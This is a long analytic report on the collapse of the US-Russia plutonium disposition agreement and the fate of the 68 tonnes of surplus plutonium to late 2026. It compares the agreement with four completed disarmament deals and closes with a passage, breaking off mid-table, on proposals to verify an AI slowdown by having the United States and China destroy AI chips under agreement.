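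Many Americans who followed the issue also saw an advantage in Russia's decision. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Russia Suspends Plutonium Agreement* argued that it removed the last reason to support the MOX plant. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The End of the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2016) called it a dark cloud with a silver lining. Lyman's *Let's Get a Better Deal on Plutonium Disposition* (2016) urged President-elect Trump to renegotiate the agreement. Those who saw an advantage were mostly opponents of MOX and do not speak for the government. But in December, according to Tabirian's *IAEA to Monitor U.S. Plutonium Disposal, but No Talk of PMDA Resumption*, Countryman confirmed that American officials had not talked to Russia about reversing its decision.

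The plutonium agreement's low value to Russia helps explain why Russia chose to suspend it. Russia kept implementing New START, the treaty limiting both countries' long-range nuclear weapons, for more than six years after that suspension. New START limited American missiles and gave Moscow information about them, while the plutonium agreement offered much less that Russia could not get on its own. Obama had made nuclear security one of his main causes, so Russia could embarrass him by suspending the agreement while losing little itself.

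Podvig said that the logic of Russia's decision to suspend "just escapes me", because Russia gave up its influence over the American program. Russian leaders evidently cared more about sending a public signal than about prolonging American waste, or had not thought about the decision in those terms.

Most likely, Russia acted because of its wider quarrel with the United States, and chose the plutonium agreement because it had a plausible complaint about it and little to lose. Better consultation by Washington would have removed part of that complaint, but it probably would not have protected the agreement in October 2016, when Russia was also suspending nuclear cooperation that involved no such dispute.

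### Evidence that could settle the question

Diplomatic records from 2013 to 2016 would show whether American officials offered to discuss dilution and how the Russians replied. Podvig's explanation would be much stronger if Russia repeatedly asked for consultations and got no answer. If Russia instead refused American offers to talk, as Lyman says, its complaint about consent would look more like a pretext. The classified version of the State Department's 2018 report covers later exchanges about the suspension, which would reveal less about its causes.

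Russian drafts of the decree would be even more useful. If officials began preparing it soon after the February budget request and added the demands about NATO and sanctions only at the end, the change of method probably started the process. If they wrote it in the last days of September, alongside the orders suspending the other two agreements, the plutonium dispute was probably just a justification. Rosatom's advice to the Kremlin would help show whether anyone in the Russian government argued for keeping the agreement, and what they thought Russia would lose without it.

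## What became of the plutonium after 2016

Ten years after Russia suspended the agreement, nearly all of the 68 tonnes are still in storage. The United States buried a small amount of diluted plutonium, then halted most of that work and began looking for companies to take some of the surplus as reactor fuel. It is also moving some of its surplus back into the military stock. Russia appears to have left its 34 tonnes untouched. The table shows the position in mid-November 2026.

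| | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Burned in a reactor since 2016 | None | None known |
| Diluted | At least as much as the amount buried | None known |
| Buried | Probably less than 1 t, some or all of it possibly from other surplus stock | None known |
| Offered to reactor companies | 19.7 t, part of it possibly from other surplus stock; no signed deal known | None |
| Being reclassified for military use | Surplus pits, tonnage not given; the 34 t include 26.2 t of pits | None known |
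| Still in storage | Nearly all | Probably all |
| What outsiders can't check | The weight of plutonium in each shipment; how many pits the military is taking back | Almost everything, because inspections never began |

The American entries don't add up to 34 tonnes. The Energy Department has more than 50 tons of surplus plutonium in all, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. seeks to give weapons-grade plutonium to startups for fuel*. The department rarely reports the plutonium covered by the agreement separately from the rest.

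### Thirteen months of official dilution

The Energy Department canceled the fuel plant in 2018 but did not formally adopt dilution for the 34 tonnes until April 2024, in NNSA's *Record of Decision for the Final Environmental Impact Statement* (2024). Workers at Savannah River were already diluting other surplus plutonium. The National Academies committee had described that work as part of a parallel plan, run by a different office of the department, to bury up to 6 tonnes of plutonium that did not come from pits.

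In 2023 the New Mexico repository received 18 shipments of diluted plutonium, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2024). Savannah River had a single glovebox for diluting the plutonium, and the program's eventual goal was 208 shipments a year. At 42 drums a truck and 300 grams a drum, 18 full trucks would have held about 230 kilograms of plutonium. At that rate, burying 34 tonnes would take about 150 years.

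Dilution accounted for more than half of Savannah River's waste shipments to the repository in fiscal 2024, according to Exchange Monitor's *Most SRS WIPP shipments in fiscal 24 resulted from downblend program*. If shipments continued at roughly the 2023 rate, they would total less than a tonne of plutonium over the four years to the end of 2026. This estimate is rough because the repository's public records give the number of trucks rather than the kilograms of plutonium. Defense Daily's *NNSA Says It Removed Some Lawsuit-Related Plutonium From South Carolina* reports that NNSA didn't give the amount when it announced the removal of some of the plutonium at issue in the state's lawsuit.

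The pits, or warhead cores, make up most of the 34 tonnes and were even further from disposal. The United States also wants to make at least 80 new pits a year by the 2030s, which requires some of the same buildings and skilled workers as disposal. NNSA acknowledged that its drive to make new pits had delayed disposal of the old ones (Defense Daily's *NNSA Kicks Can on Facility Crucial to Disposing of Old Warhead Cores*).

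On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered the Energy Secretary to halt dilution. Washington had wanted to use this method since 2016 but had never obtained Russia's consent. It had formally chosen dilution for the 34 tonnes of plutonium thirteen months before the order.

### Plutonium returning to the military

The order makes an exception for the department's legal obligations to South Carolina (Federal Register, 2025), which involve removing about 9.5 tonnes of plutonium (IPFM, 2025). The department was to process other surplus plutonium and offer it to industry as material for reactor fuel.

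The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025) still included three more gloveboxes for diluting plutonium at Savannah River, due by April 2031, while officials studied which plutonium companies could use. A year later, in its *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the department said it was ending the glovebox project because one existing glovebox could handle the plutonium that neither industry nor the military wanted. The office in charge also changed its name from Plutonium Disposition to Plutonium Management.

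Much of the disposal equipment is going to the weapons program. The new gloveboxes are to go to the plant for making pits that NNSA is building out of the unfinished MOX facility at Savannah River. Three public interest groups put the plant's cost at $30 billion in a statement carried by nuclear-news (*Public Interest Groups Warn National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) on Plutonium Giveaway*, 2026). The line at Los Alamos that turns old pits into oxide is also moving to the weapons side. That transfer accounts for most of a proposed cut in the disposal office's budget from $147 million to $79 million. Without that line or a replacement, the United States can't prepare its surplus pits for dilution or for MOX fuel.

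The Department of Energy also wants to keep some of the plutonium. It told Congress that NNSA had identified surplus pits and other weapons-grade plutonium that "will be needed to support defense purposes" and was working to reclassify them as vital to defense, but it did not say how many tonnes. According to the public interest groups, the dilution program had covered 40 tonnes. If the 19.7 tonnes offered to industry all come from that stock, about 20 tonnes remain for the military and burial combined. The military's share could be larger if some of industry's plutonium comes from elsewhere.

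NNSA now plans to take back plutonium that it never diluted. This probably doesn't breach the wording of the plutonium agreement, whose explicit ban on military use applied only after plutonium had arrived at a disposal facility. But it comes close to the reversal that the Academy's committee feared in 1994. Putin complained in 2016 about a different risk, that the United States could dig up plutonium it had diluted.

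### Nearly 20 tonnes for reactor companies

The department's new Surplus Plutonium Utilization Program is offering 19.7 tonnes, 10.1 tonnes from NNSA and the rest from other parts of the department. *Trump Administration Providing Weapons Grade Plutonium to Sam Altman* (Wilkins, 2025) reports that the program opened applications on 21 October 2025 and was due to announce its choices by the end of that year. The program named five companies on 26 May 2026, almost five months late: Oklo, Exodys Energy, Flibe Energy, SHINE Technologies and Standard Nuclear. Oklo, a Californian company developing small reactors, plans to work with Newcleo, a European reactor developer. SHINE specializes in recycling used nuclear fuel.

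Negotiations began the next day and were still going on when the Department of Energy (2026) described them on 22 June. No signed agreement had become public by mid-November. The companies would have to agree with the government on how to move and guard the plutonium, and pay for designing, building, running and dismantling any plant that processed it.

The government's case is partly financial. Josh Jarrell, a senior official in the department's nuclear energy office, called the surplus plutonium a "multi-billion-dollar financial drain on taxpayers" that could become an energy asset. The department also promises binding safeguards, continuous monitoring and independent oversight.

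Officials and companies also point to a shortage of reactor fuel. Many new reactor designs need uranium more highly enriched than ordinary fuel, and Russia was the main supplier until its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, according to Nilsen's *The Trump administration is working on a deal to give weapons-grade plutonium*. Jacob DeWitte, Oklo's chief executive, wants to use plutonium as "bridge fuel" until American companies can enrich enough uranium.

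Plutonium fuel may not be ready in time to cover the shortage of enriched uranium. On 12 November 2026 Oklo (2026) announced contracts for enriched uranium from Centrus, an American supplier, with deliveries starting in 2029 and enough fuel for up to five reactors for several years. Companies and laboratories are still developing fuels that contain plutonium. Two weeks before Oklo's announcement, a research agency within the Energy Department chose eight projects on such fuels, including one each from Oklo and Standard Nuclear. The agency hopes to cut the time needed to qualify a new fuel from decades to less than seven years (The Vanguard USA's *INL to irradiate molten plutonium chloride fuel for ARPA-E* (2026)). Some plutonium fuels may be ready sooner, but one that took seven years would arrive after the shortage it was meant to relieve.

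### The proliferation critics

In September 2025, Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Don Beyer and John Garamendi, all Democrats, wrote that giving weapons-usable plutonium to private industry would make it easier for hostile states or terrorists to get a bomb. They also argued that the United States could not discourage other countries from using plutonium in civilian reactors if it did so itself. The Steady State's *Plutonium Giveaway Another Rash Step* makes a similar argument about American policy against spreading such materials.

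Others doubt that the companies can do the work safely or cheaply. In *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons* (Kovac 2026), Scott Roecker of NTI said that Japan had spent billions of dollars on plutonium recycling without getting its program running, and that France subsidizes its own. No American reactor now in operation was built for plutonium fuel. Daniel Speyer, who teaches nuclear engineering at New York University, was not convinced that start-ups could store the material properly. Lyman, who has long preferred burial, said that he didn't trust the federal government to impose the right standards on the start-ups.

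The argument about setting an example is the weaker one, since France, Japan and Russia went ahead with civilian plutonium programs while the United States discouraged them. The security argument is harder to answer. At 4 kilograms per weapon, 19.7 tonnes is enough for more than 4,900 weapons. Plants that handle plutonium as powder or liquid have trouble accounting for every gram, because some of it sticks to pipes and filters. An error of 0.1 percent across 19.7 tonnes would be about 20 kilograms, enough for five weapons, and could conceal a theft of that size. Burial also involves handling powder, but the work is done at one guarded federal site and doesn't require shipping separated plutonium to private plants.

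Making the companies pay improves on the MOX contract, under which the government covered nearly all the overruns. But a start-up that ran out of money could leave the government with half-processed plutonium and a contaminated building. Two of the old problems also remain, since the companies have no finished fuel plant and will need reactors to burn the fuel in.

The department is preparing to do some of the processing itself. In March 2026 it decided to restart HB-Line, a plutonium processing facility at Savannah River, partly to work with industry on MOX fuel for advanced reactors. In September, lawyers for two of the public interest groups and a local resident demanded an environmental review of the entire policy change and gave the government 30 days to reply. The groups have some leverage because their earlier lawsuit forced NNSA to prepare a nationwide review of pit production. They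 also object that Energy Secretary Chris Wright sat on Oklo's board until he took office (nuclear-news).

If the companies succeed, they will irradiate plutonium that the United States had planned to bury, which is closer to what Russia always wanted. But Russia would have no right to check the used fuel. The order that created the program also promotes reprocessing, which the plutonium agreement had banned for such fuel until disposal was complete.

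### What Russia has done with its 34 tonnes

Russia appears to have run its new fast reactor, the BN-800, on civilian plutonium, as Lyman had suspected it might. Rosatom finished converting the reactor to a full core of MOX fuel in 2022, and it says the plutonium in that fuel came from commercial reactors. There is no public evidence that any of the 34 tonnes has gone into the BN-800.

The evidence that Russia has not burned its weapons plutonium comes largely from Rosatom, because the agreement's inspectors never started work. Rosatom has little reason to lie, since burning the plutonium would have let Russia claim that it alone was keeping the agreement. Even if Rosatom's claim were false, most of the plutonium would still exist. Four years of burning at the 1.5 tonnes a year once planned for Russia's two fast reactors would have used about 6 of the 34 tonnes and left 28.

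Russia also has a practical reason to use civilian plutonium first. Reactor-grade plutonium contains considerable plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium in about 14 years. Americium is a strong source of radiation and makes fuel harder to manufacture. Weapons-grade plutonium contains very little plutonium-241, so it stores much better. If a country regards all its plutonium as future fuel, it makes sense to burn the civilian material first and store the weapons-grade material.

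The 34 tonnes are probably where they were in 2016. Russia keeps plutonium from weapons in a purpose-built store at its Mayak plant in the Urals, but outsiders can't confirm how much is there.

### The 2025 denunciation

Russia's lower house voted to denounce the agreement on 8 October 2025, the upper house approved the law on 22 October, and Putin signed it on 27 October. IPFM's *Law On Denunciation of the Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement* (2025) contains a translation of the law, which is a single sentence and gives no reasons.

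In its note to parliament, the Russian government repeated its 2016 complaints, mainly about sanctions and NATO but also about the change of disposal method. By then the United States had given up most of the dilution plan that Russia objected to, which again suggests that the method was not the main issue.

The denunciation made little immediate difference because Russia had suspended the agreement nine years earlier. But reviving the 2010 limits on breeding plutonium in the BN-600 and BN-800 reactors would now require a new agreement.

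Putin's 2016 decree barred any military use of the 34 tonnes, and the 2025 law did not revoke the decree. Podvig therefore assumes that the ban remains in force until a new decree cancels it. This reading is reasonable but fragile, because the ban was part of a decree suspending an agreement that Russia has now left. A Russian lawyer could argue that the whole decree has lost its purpose.

Podvig puts more weight on the practical argument that neither country will use this plutonium for weapons because both already have far more than they need. This is convincing for Russia, which has about 88 tonnes in weapons or available for them and could not use another 34 in the foreseeable future.

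The American budget request is evidence against the other half of his prediction. He is right about the quantities. At 80 new pits a year and 4 kilograms each, the 38.4 tonnes that the United States already has for weapons would last 120 years, even without recycling old pits. But NNSA says it needs some of the surplus anyway for "defense purposes", which could include research and testing as well as warheads. Some surplus pits may also be easier to use than those in the reserve. Having enough plutonium did not stop the United States from taking some back, so it may not stop Russia either.

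## Disposal deals between the same rivals that were carried out

Washington and Moscow carried out four other deals to give up weapons or the means of making them. Russia sold the United States the uranium from 500 tonnes of bomb material. Both countries destroyed a whole class of missiles, Russia closed its last plutonium-producing reactors, and both destroyed their declared chemical weapons. Three of the four had serious problems, and two finished at least ten years late.

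### Buying Russia's bomb uranium

In October 1991 Thomas Neff, a physicist at MIT, proposed in a newspaper article that the United States buy uranium from Soviet warheads and use it as reactor fuel. In February 1993 the United States and Russia signed an agreement to do this, and the program became known as "Megatons to Megawatts". Russia promised to dilute 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, over 20 years. Russian plants diluted the uranium from more than 90 percent uranium-235 to the 3 to 5 percent that power reactors use, then shipped it to USEC, an American company that sold it to electricity companies. Each tonne of weapons uranium made about 30 tonnes of fuel.

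Russia expected to earn about $12 billion, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000), which works out to $24 million per tonne of bomb material. By comparison, the Energy Department's working group estimated in 2014 that the American MOX program would cost about another $740 million per tonne of plutonium.

Payment problems nearly stopped the deal. About two-thirds of the price was for enrichment, which concentrates the uranium-235, and USEC paid that part in cash. The other third was for the natural uranium in the fuel. After Congress passed a law in 1996 to privatize USEC, Russia received an equal amount of natural uranium for this part instead of money. Russia had trouble selling that uranium because the United States and Europe restricted imports and the market price fell below Russia's minimum.

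Russia halted deliveries for much of 1997 and again from late 1998 into early 1999. GAO counted five interruptions by 2000, three of them over the unsold uranium. By the end of 1999 Russia had diluted about 75 tonnes instead of the planned 94.

American officials spent money and political effort to restart deliveries. In October 1998 Congress appropriated $325 million to buy the natural uranium from the 1997 and 1998 deliveries. The two governments completed the purchase in March 1999, the same month NATO began bombing Yugoslavia over Russia's objections. In May 2000 Russia stopped shipments again because a Swiss company with a claim against the Russian government might have seized the payments through an American court. President Clinton declared a national emergency in June to protect the money and uranium from seizure, and shipments resumed. American officials made no comparable effort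 to revive the plutonium agreement in the months after Russia suspended it.

USEC was another weak point. In 1999, a year after its privatization, the company considered resigning as the government's agent unless the government paid it $200 million for lost profits. The Energy Department doubted its figures and paid nothing. USEC stayed because it decided that leaving would cost it more than staying, but the government had no plan for replacing it.

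American monitors worked in the Russian dilution plants, and Russian monitors checked that the United States used the fuel only for peaceful purposes. But GAO reported in 2000 that the Americans had no access to the plants where Russia took warheads apart, so they could not confirm for themselves that the uranium came from weapons. This mattered less than it might have because any bomb-grade uranium that Russia diluted was no longer available for weapons, wherever it came from.

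Russia finished delivering the uranium in December 2013, on schedule and about three months before it annexed Crimea. The later dispute could not undo the deal, because the uranium had already left Russia as reactor fuel. At its peak, the fuel supplied about 10 percent of American electricity. Russia still had hundreds of tonnes of highly enriched uranium and the plants to make more.

A less visible drawback for the United States was its dependence on Russian fuel. By 2000 Russian uranium made up more than half of USEC's sales, and the company was about to stop enrichment at one of its two plants. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it was supplying about a quarter of the nuclear fuel used in American reactors. The fuel shortage that American officials now hope to ease with surplus plutonium partly results from this dependence.

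### Destroying missiles

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The two countries had three years from 1 June 1988 to destroy 2,692 missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. Richter notes in *Implementing the INF-Treaty* that the two countries also had to destroy the launchers and support structures.

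Destroying the missiles was simple and needed no new industry. Crews burned or blew up the rocket stages and cut cruise missiles in half lengthwise. Each country paid for its own work while the other's inspectors watched. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the United States eliminated its last Pershing II on 6 May 1991 and the Soviet Union finished its eliminations on 12 May, so both sides were done about three weeks ahead of the deadline.

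Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many missiles as the United States, but both ended with none of the banned types. A total ban is easier to check than a reduction, because a single banned missile found anywhere is a violation. The PMDA instead required both countries to dispose of the same tonnage of plutonium, which would have left them with unequal stocks.

In 1987, before the INF Treaty was signed, Soviet negotiators demanded that it also cover the American-owned warheads on West Germany's Pershing IA missiles. The Americans replied that the talks were only about American and Soviet missiles, according to the U.S. Department of Defense. West Germany resolved the dispute by offering to scrap the missiles itself. Bulgaria also had missiles of a banned type and did not destroy them until 2002, when it did so with American money (Arms Control Association's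 *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*).

The treaty did not require anyone to destroy a nuclear warhead. Before destroying a missile, its owner could remove the warhead device and the guidance system and keep the plutonium. Some of that plutonium may have been part of the surplus that the two presidents declared in the 1990s.

The right to inspect ended in May 2001. The United States later accused Russia of building a new missile in the banned range and withdrew from the treaty in August 2019, after giving the required six months' notice. The 2,692 missiles had been destroyed, but both countries were now free to build new ones.

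### Closing the last plutonium reactors

By 1992 Russia had shut down ten of its 13 plutonium production reactors. The remaining three, two at Seversk and one at Zheleznogorsk in Siberia, made up to 1.2 tonnes of weapons-grade plutonium a year, enough for about 300 weapons. They also supplied heat and electricity to nearly 300,000 people in cities where the temperature can drop to minus 40 degrees, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2004).

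In 1994 Russia agreed to close the three reactors by 2000. The agreement never entered into force because the two countries could not agree on who would pay for replacement heat and power. In 1997 they planned instead to modify the reactor cores so that the reactors could keep heating the cities without producing fuel that was easy to turn into weapons plutonium. The United States spent about $42.5 million studying the idea, which ran into technical and political obstacles.

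Bellona, citing the *Philadelphia Inquirer*, reported that the Pentagon and its allies in the House of Representatives then tried to scrap the whole agreement. In 2003 the two governments settled on a third plan. The United States would pay to refurbish one fossil fuel power plant and build another, and Russia would close the reactors once the plants could replace them.

In 2004, GAO doubted that Russia was committed to this plan. Russia had refused to reduce plutonium production in the meantime, for example through longer summer maintenance, and had turned down American help with safety. Thousands of reactor workers would also lose their jobs. But Russia closed the Seversk reactors in April and June 2008, and the last reactor on 15 April 2010 (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *Russia no longer produces weapon materials*, 2010).

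The American government first estimated that the power plants would cost $466 million. Bellona's *Seversk plutonium reactors to shut down ahead of schedule* (2008) put the American commitment at $926 million, while Interfax's *Russia closes last plutonium-producing reactor* reported that the United States had provided $728 million. By either figure, the United States covered a large cost overrun.

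Under the 1997 agreement, each country's staff regularly inspected the other's closed reactors. American monitors also measured the plutonium that the three Russian reactors had made since 1997 and checked that it stayed in storage. Russia has not restarted the reactors since relations broke down. It has little reason to, because they were already 20 years past their design life in 2004 and the cities they used to heat now have other heating.

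The ten-year delay also allowed more plutonium production. At 1.2 tonnes a year, the reactors could have made about 10 tonnes after the original closing date. The International Panel on Fissile Materials puts their output since 1994 at 18 tonnes, more than the 15 that von Hippel and Takubo count. The reactor deal stopped production, but disposal of about half of the plutonium already made depended on the PMDA, which failed.

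### Destroying chemical weapons

Russia declared 39,967 tonnes of chemical agents and the United States about 28,000. Together they had roughly 94 percent of the 72,304 tonnes that countries declared and destroyed under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a worldwide treaty that took effect in April 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty's inspections, reported that total when it announced the last destruction (OPCW (2023)). The two countries had signed their own agreement in 1990, but it never took effect.

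The Chemical Weapons Convention required members to destroy 1 percent of their most dangerous weapons within three years of its entry into force, 20 percent within five, 45 percent within seven and all of them within ten. Russia missed the first deadline. Jonathan Tucker, a weapons expert cited by the Indian defense institute IDSA (2017), blamed the financial crisis of August 1998 and infighting within the government.

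Russia opened its first plant for destroying chemical weapons in 2002. Workers there drained the agents from weapons and storage tanks and mixed them with hot water and caustic chemicals (Sanders-Zakre 2017, *Russia Destroys Last Chemical Weapons*). Russia had destroyed about 30 percent of its stock by 2009 and 85 percent by 2015. International inspectors verified the work at seven plants (OPCW).

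The Russian government spent more than $5 billion destroying its chemical weapons, and more than 15 countries helped. Russia relied on American and other Western aid at first but later paid for the program on its own as its economy recovered, according to HeraldNet's *Russia reports destruction of all remaining chemical weapons*.

American officials had more trouble with local communities than with Russia. The Army first planned to destroy the chemical weapons in three central incinerators, but moving them was so unpopular that Congress banned it. The Army then had to build a plant at each of eight storage sites on the mainland, in addition to one on a Pacific island. Residents and environmental groups fought the incinerators with lawsuits and protests. GAO's *Chemical Weapons and Materiel* (1997) found that the cost and schedule depended largely on whether states and communities agreed with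 the disposal method.

Congress also made the Army look for alternatives to incineration, and the last two sites, in Colorado and Kentucky, mostly used chemical neutralization. American weapons were slower to destroy than Russian ones because more of them contained explosives. The United States had destroyed nearly 90 percent of its stock by January 2012 (U.S. Department of Defense), but did not finish until 7 July 2023.

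Chemical weapons destruction was the only one of the four deals still under way when Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. Russia finished destroying its stockpile on 27 September 2017, almost a year after suspending the plutonium agreement. President Putin marked the occasion by criticizing the United States for missing its deadlines (The Moscow Times, *Blasting U.S., Putin Orders Destruction of Russia's Last Chemical Weapons*, 2017). He had made much the same complaint about the MOX plant in 2016, but this time Russia had kept destroying its own stock. The United States finished destroying its stockpile in the second year of the full-scale war in Ukraine.

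The inspectors could verify only what the two countries had declared. In March 2018 attackers used a Russian-developed nerve agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England. The State Department said in 2021 that Russia had not declared its whole stockpile, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Final Push for U.S. Chemical Weapons Demilitarization* (2022). Russia did destroy nearly 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, but it probably still has some.

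### The five deals compared

| | Uranium purchase | INF missiles | Reactor shutdown | Chemical weapons | PMDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of deal | Purchase | Reciprocal destruction | Mostly a purchase | Reciprocal destruction under a worldwide treaty | Reciprocal disposal, with aid to Russia |
| Amount | 500 t of bomb-grade uranium | 1,846 Soviet and 846 American missiles | 3 reactors, making up to 1.2 t of plutonium a year | 39,967 t Russian, about 28,000 t American | 34 t of plutonium each |
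| First signed | 1993 | 1987 | 1994 | 1993 | 2000 |
| Finished | 2013, on time | 1991, on time | 2010, 10 years late | Russia 2017, 10 years late; US 2023, 16 years late | Never; Russia left in 2025 |
| Who paid | USEC, from fuel sales, and Congress | Each for its own | Mainly the US | Each for its own, with foreign aid to Russia | Each for its own, with up to $400 million promised to Russia |
| Method | Dilution into reactor fuel | Burning, explosives, cutting | Replacement power plants, then closure | Incineration and chemical neutralization | Reactor fuel; the US later chose dilution and burial |
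| Checks | Monitors in each other's plants | Inspectors at every elimination | Inspection of closed reactors and stored plutonium | OPCW inspectors | Inspections never began |
| What nearly stopped it | Russia's lost revenue | West German missiles, before signature | Dispute over who would pay | Russia's finances; American costs and local opposition | Stopped by the change of method and the wider quarrel |
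| After relations soured | Uranium gone | Missiles gone, but new ones allowed since 2019 | Reactors still closed | Declared stocks gone, doubts about undeclared ones | Nearly all the plutonium in storage |

### Over budget and still finished

The American chemical weapons program is a good test of the idea that cost overruns end disposal deals. The Army first estimated that the program would cost $1.7 billion and finish in 1994. By 1995 the estimate was $11.9 billion, the target date was 2004, and the Army had destroyed only 2 percent of the stockpile (GAO, *Chemical Weapons Disposal*, 1995). In September 2003 the estimate passed $25 billion (GAO). The Arms Control Association calculates that the United States had spent $41.7 billion, in 2021 dollars, by the end of fiscal 2022.

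The chemical program had a larger cost overrun than the MOX program but was still completed. Its real cost was about ten times the first estimate, after adjusting for consumer prices, which rose to about two and a half times their mid-1980s level by 2021. The expected cost of the whole MOX program, excluding money already spent, rose roughly five- or sixfold after inflation between 2002 and 2015.

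Congress was willing to pay for chemical weapons destruction. The defense spending bill for 2022 set aside nearly $1.1 billion for it, three times what the MOX plant was getting in its last years. One reason was that old munitions full of nerve agent endangered people living nearby. Plutonium can stay in guarded storage for decades, so Congress could put off disposal with less immediate risk.

Congress had also ordered the Army to destroy most of the stockpile in 1985, eight years before countries signed the convention. The law covered only the older weapons, and the United States was planning to build new ones, so the Arms Control Association is generous in seeing it as an early sign of American commitment to disarmament. But the Army's duty under it did not depend on what Russia did.

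The two treaties also had different rules for changing the disposal method. The Chemical Weapons Convention let each country choose how to destroy its weapons, as long as it did not dump them in water, bury them or burn them in open pits. The United States therefore did not need Russia's permission when Congress pushed the Army away from incineration. The PMDA required Russia's consent to a change of method, so the overrun at the fuel plant led to a dispute with Russia.

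Other countries were flexible about deadlines as well. The convention allowed extensions only to 2012, and when the United States asked for that date, its ambassador openly said the country did not expect to meet it. The other members later accepted a new American deadline of 2023. Russia also needed more time, which made it harder for either country to treat the other's delay as a reason to leave the convention.

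A large cost overrun is therefore not enough by itself to end a deal between these two rivals. It is more likely to do so if the owner can safely postpone the work or needs the other side's consent to use a cheaper method.

### Purchases and reciprocal destruction

The uranium deal was a sale and did not require the United States to destroy any of its own uranium, although it separately diluted some of its surplus. The reactor shutdown was close to a sale, since the United States had already closed its own plutonium production reactors and promised only not to restart them. The INF Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention required both countries to destroy weapons.

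In a purchase, the seller needs to know that the buyer will keep paying, but doesn't need to worry about whether the buyer is disarming too. Russia stopped deliveries when the money stopped. The buyer can fix that kind of problem by paying more, as Congress did in 1998. But this works best when the seller is short of money, as Russia was in the 1990s. By 2016, Russia was much richer.

In reciprocal destruction, each government has to show its own military and public that the other side is doing its part. Inspection therefore matters more, and a delay by one side gives the other a grievance that money can't easily settle. The INF Treaty reduced this problem because both countries could start at once and finish within three years. At the PMDA's minimum rate, disposal would have taken 26 years, and each side would have had to trust the other throughout.

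The PMDA combined the two types. By 2016 the American money mattered little to Russia, and Russia had good reason to complain that the United States had not finished its fuel plant.

### Limits of the comparison

These five cases can't show how often such deals succeed, since the four comparisons were chosen because they were completed. The tally also depends on how agreements are counted. The 1990 chemical weapons agreement and the 1994 reactor agreement both failed before later versions worked, so counting each signed agreement separately gives four successes and three failures rather than four and one.

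Comparing these cases also can't isolate a single cause of the PMDA's collapse, because the agreement differed from the uranium purchase in cost, consent rule, reciprocal terms and timing. Three of the four completed deals ended before 2014, so nobody knows whether they would have survived the break over Ukraine if they had still been under way. The chemical weapons program did survive it, but almost every country had joined the ban by then, and quitting would have put Russia at odds with all of them.

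In most of these cases, the owners were also giving up things they no longer wanted. Russia had more bomb uranium than it needed, its reactors were worn out, and both armies had little use for aging chemical weapons. The INF missiles are the main exception. The Soviet SS-20 and the American Pershing II were modern, recently deployed weapons, and the two countries destroyed all of them in three years. This shows that rivals can destroy weapons they still value, but a single case, under a Soviet leader who badly wanted to reduce military spending, is little evidence of how likely they are to do it.

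## Proposals to destroy AI chips by agreement

Companies train and run AI systems on specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), and developing a leading system takes thousands of them. Two governments that wanted to slow AI together could restrict how owners use these chips or destroy some of them. Most published plans take the first approach. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the policies in eight proposals for international AI agreements into categories that include on-site inspectors, export controls and kill switches. It has no category for the scheduled destruction of working chips.

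### Greenblatt's suggestion

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, has suggested that the United States and China each destroy a fraction of their chips once AI reaches some level of capability. He was responding to the common objection that neither country could tell whether the other was keeping a promise to slow down. Chips training a more dangerous system look much like chips answering customers' questions, so inspectors checking for a slowdown would have to find out what the chips were computing. They wouldn't need this information to confirm that chips had been destroyed, because they could watch them being shredded.

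Greenblatt accepted that a broader deal would probably be better if the two countries could make it work, because owners could keep using their chips for safety research or ordinary business. But destroying the chips would make the inspectors' job much easier.

Each government would still need a good idea of how many chips the other had. Greenblatt thought intelligence agencies could probably estimate the number to within 5 percent, which he considered enough for a minimal version of the deal. He didn't expect governments to start hiding chips until quite late, so ordinary business records would exist for most of the stock. The governments could also improve the estimates by showing each other evidence during negotiations.

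Greenblatt's suggestion is short and doesn't specify the fraction. The two governments would have to agree on when AI had reached the level that triggers destruction, and on how to measure the fraction destroyed. Suppose a country has 50 old chips, each as powerful as one Nvidia H100, and 50 new ones that are three times as powerful. If it destroys the old ones, it loses half its chips but only a quarter of its computing capacity. The governments would therefore have to count H100-equivalents, a unit of capacity equal to one H100, rather than chips.

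Greenblatt also referred readers to "Cull the GPUs", a post by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Kokotajlo heads the group behind Plan A, a much longer plan in which destroying chips has a different role.

### What a miscount would do

One reader doubted that either government could count AI chips to within 5 percent. SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg published estimates of how many AI chips the Chinese company Huawei would make in 2025 that differed by 50 percent, and the reader didn't expect intelligence agencies to do much better than independent researchers in the next few years. Business records might not settle the matter either, because China could reasonably distrust records written by American chipmakers, and the United States could likewise distrust Chinese records. A crisis would leave little time to resolve such doubts.

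The same reader pointed out that deeper cuts require more accurate counts. Suppose each country must destroy 90 percent of its chips, but one country has hidden 5 percent of its stock from the other's count. It keeps those chips as well as the 10 percent it is allowed, which leaves it with about 15 percent of its original stock, about one and a half times what the deal intended.

The exact figure is slightly lower if the 90 percent applies only to the chips that inspectors know about. If *d* is the fraction to destroy and *u* is the fraction that nobody counted, the owner keeps

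1 − *d*(1 − *u*)

of its original stock. With *d* at 0.9 and *u* at 0.05, this comes to 14.5 percent. The table applies the formula to other cases.

| Agreed cut | Intended remainder | Remainder if 1.5% is uncounted | Remainder if 5% is uncounted | Remainder if 20% is uncounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 90.2% | 90.5% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 50.8% | 52.5% | 60% |
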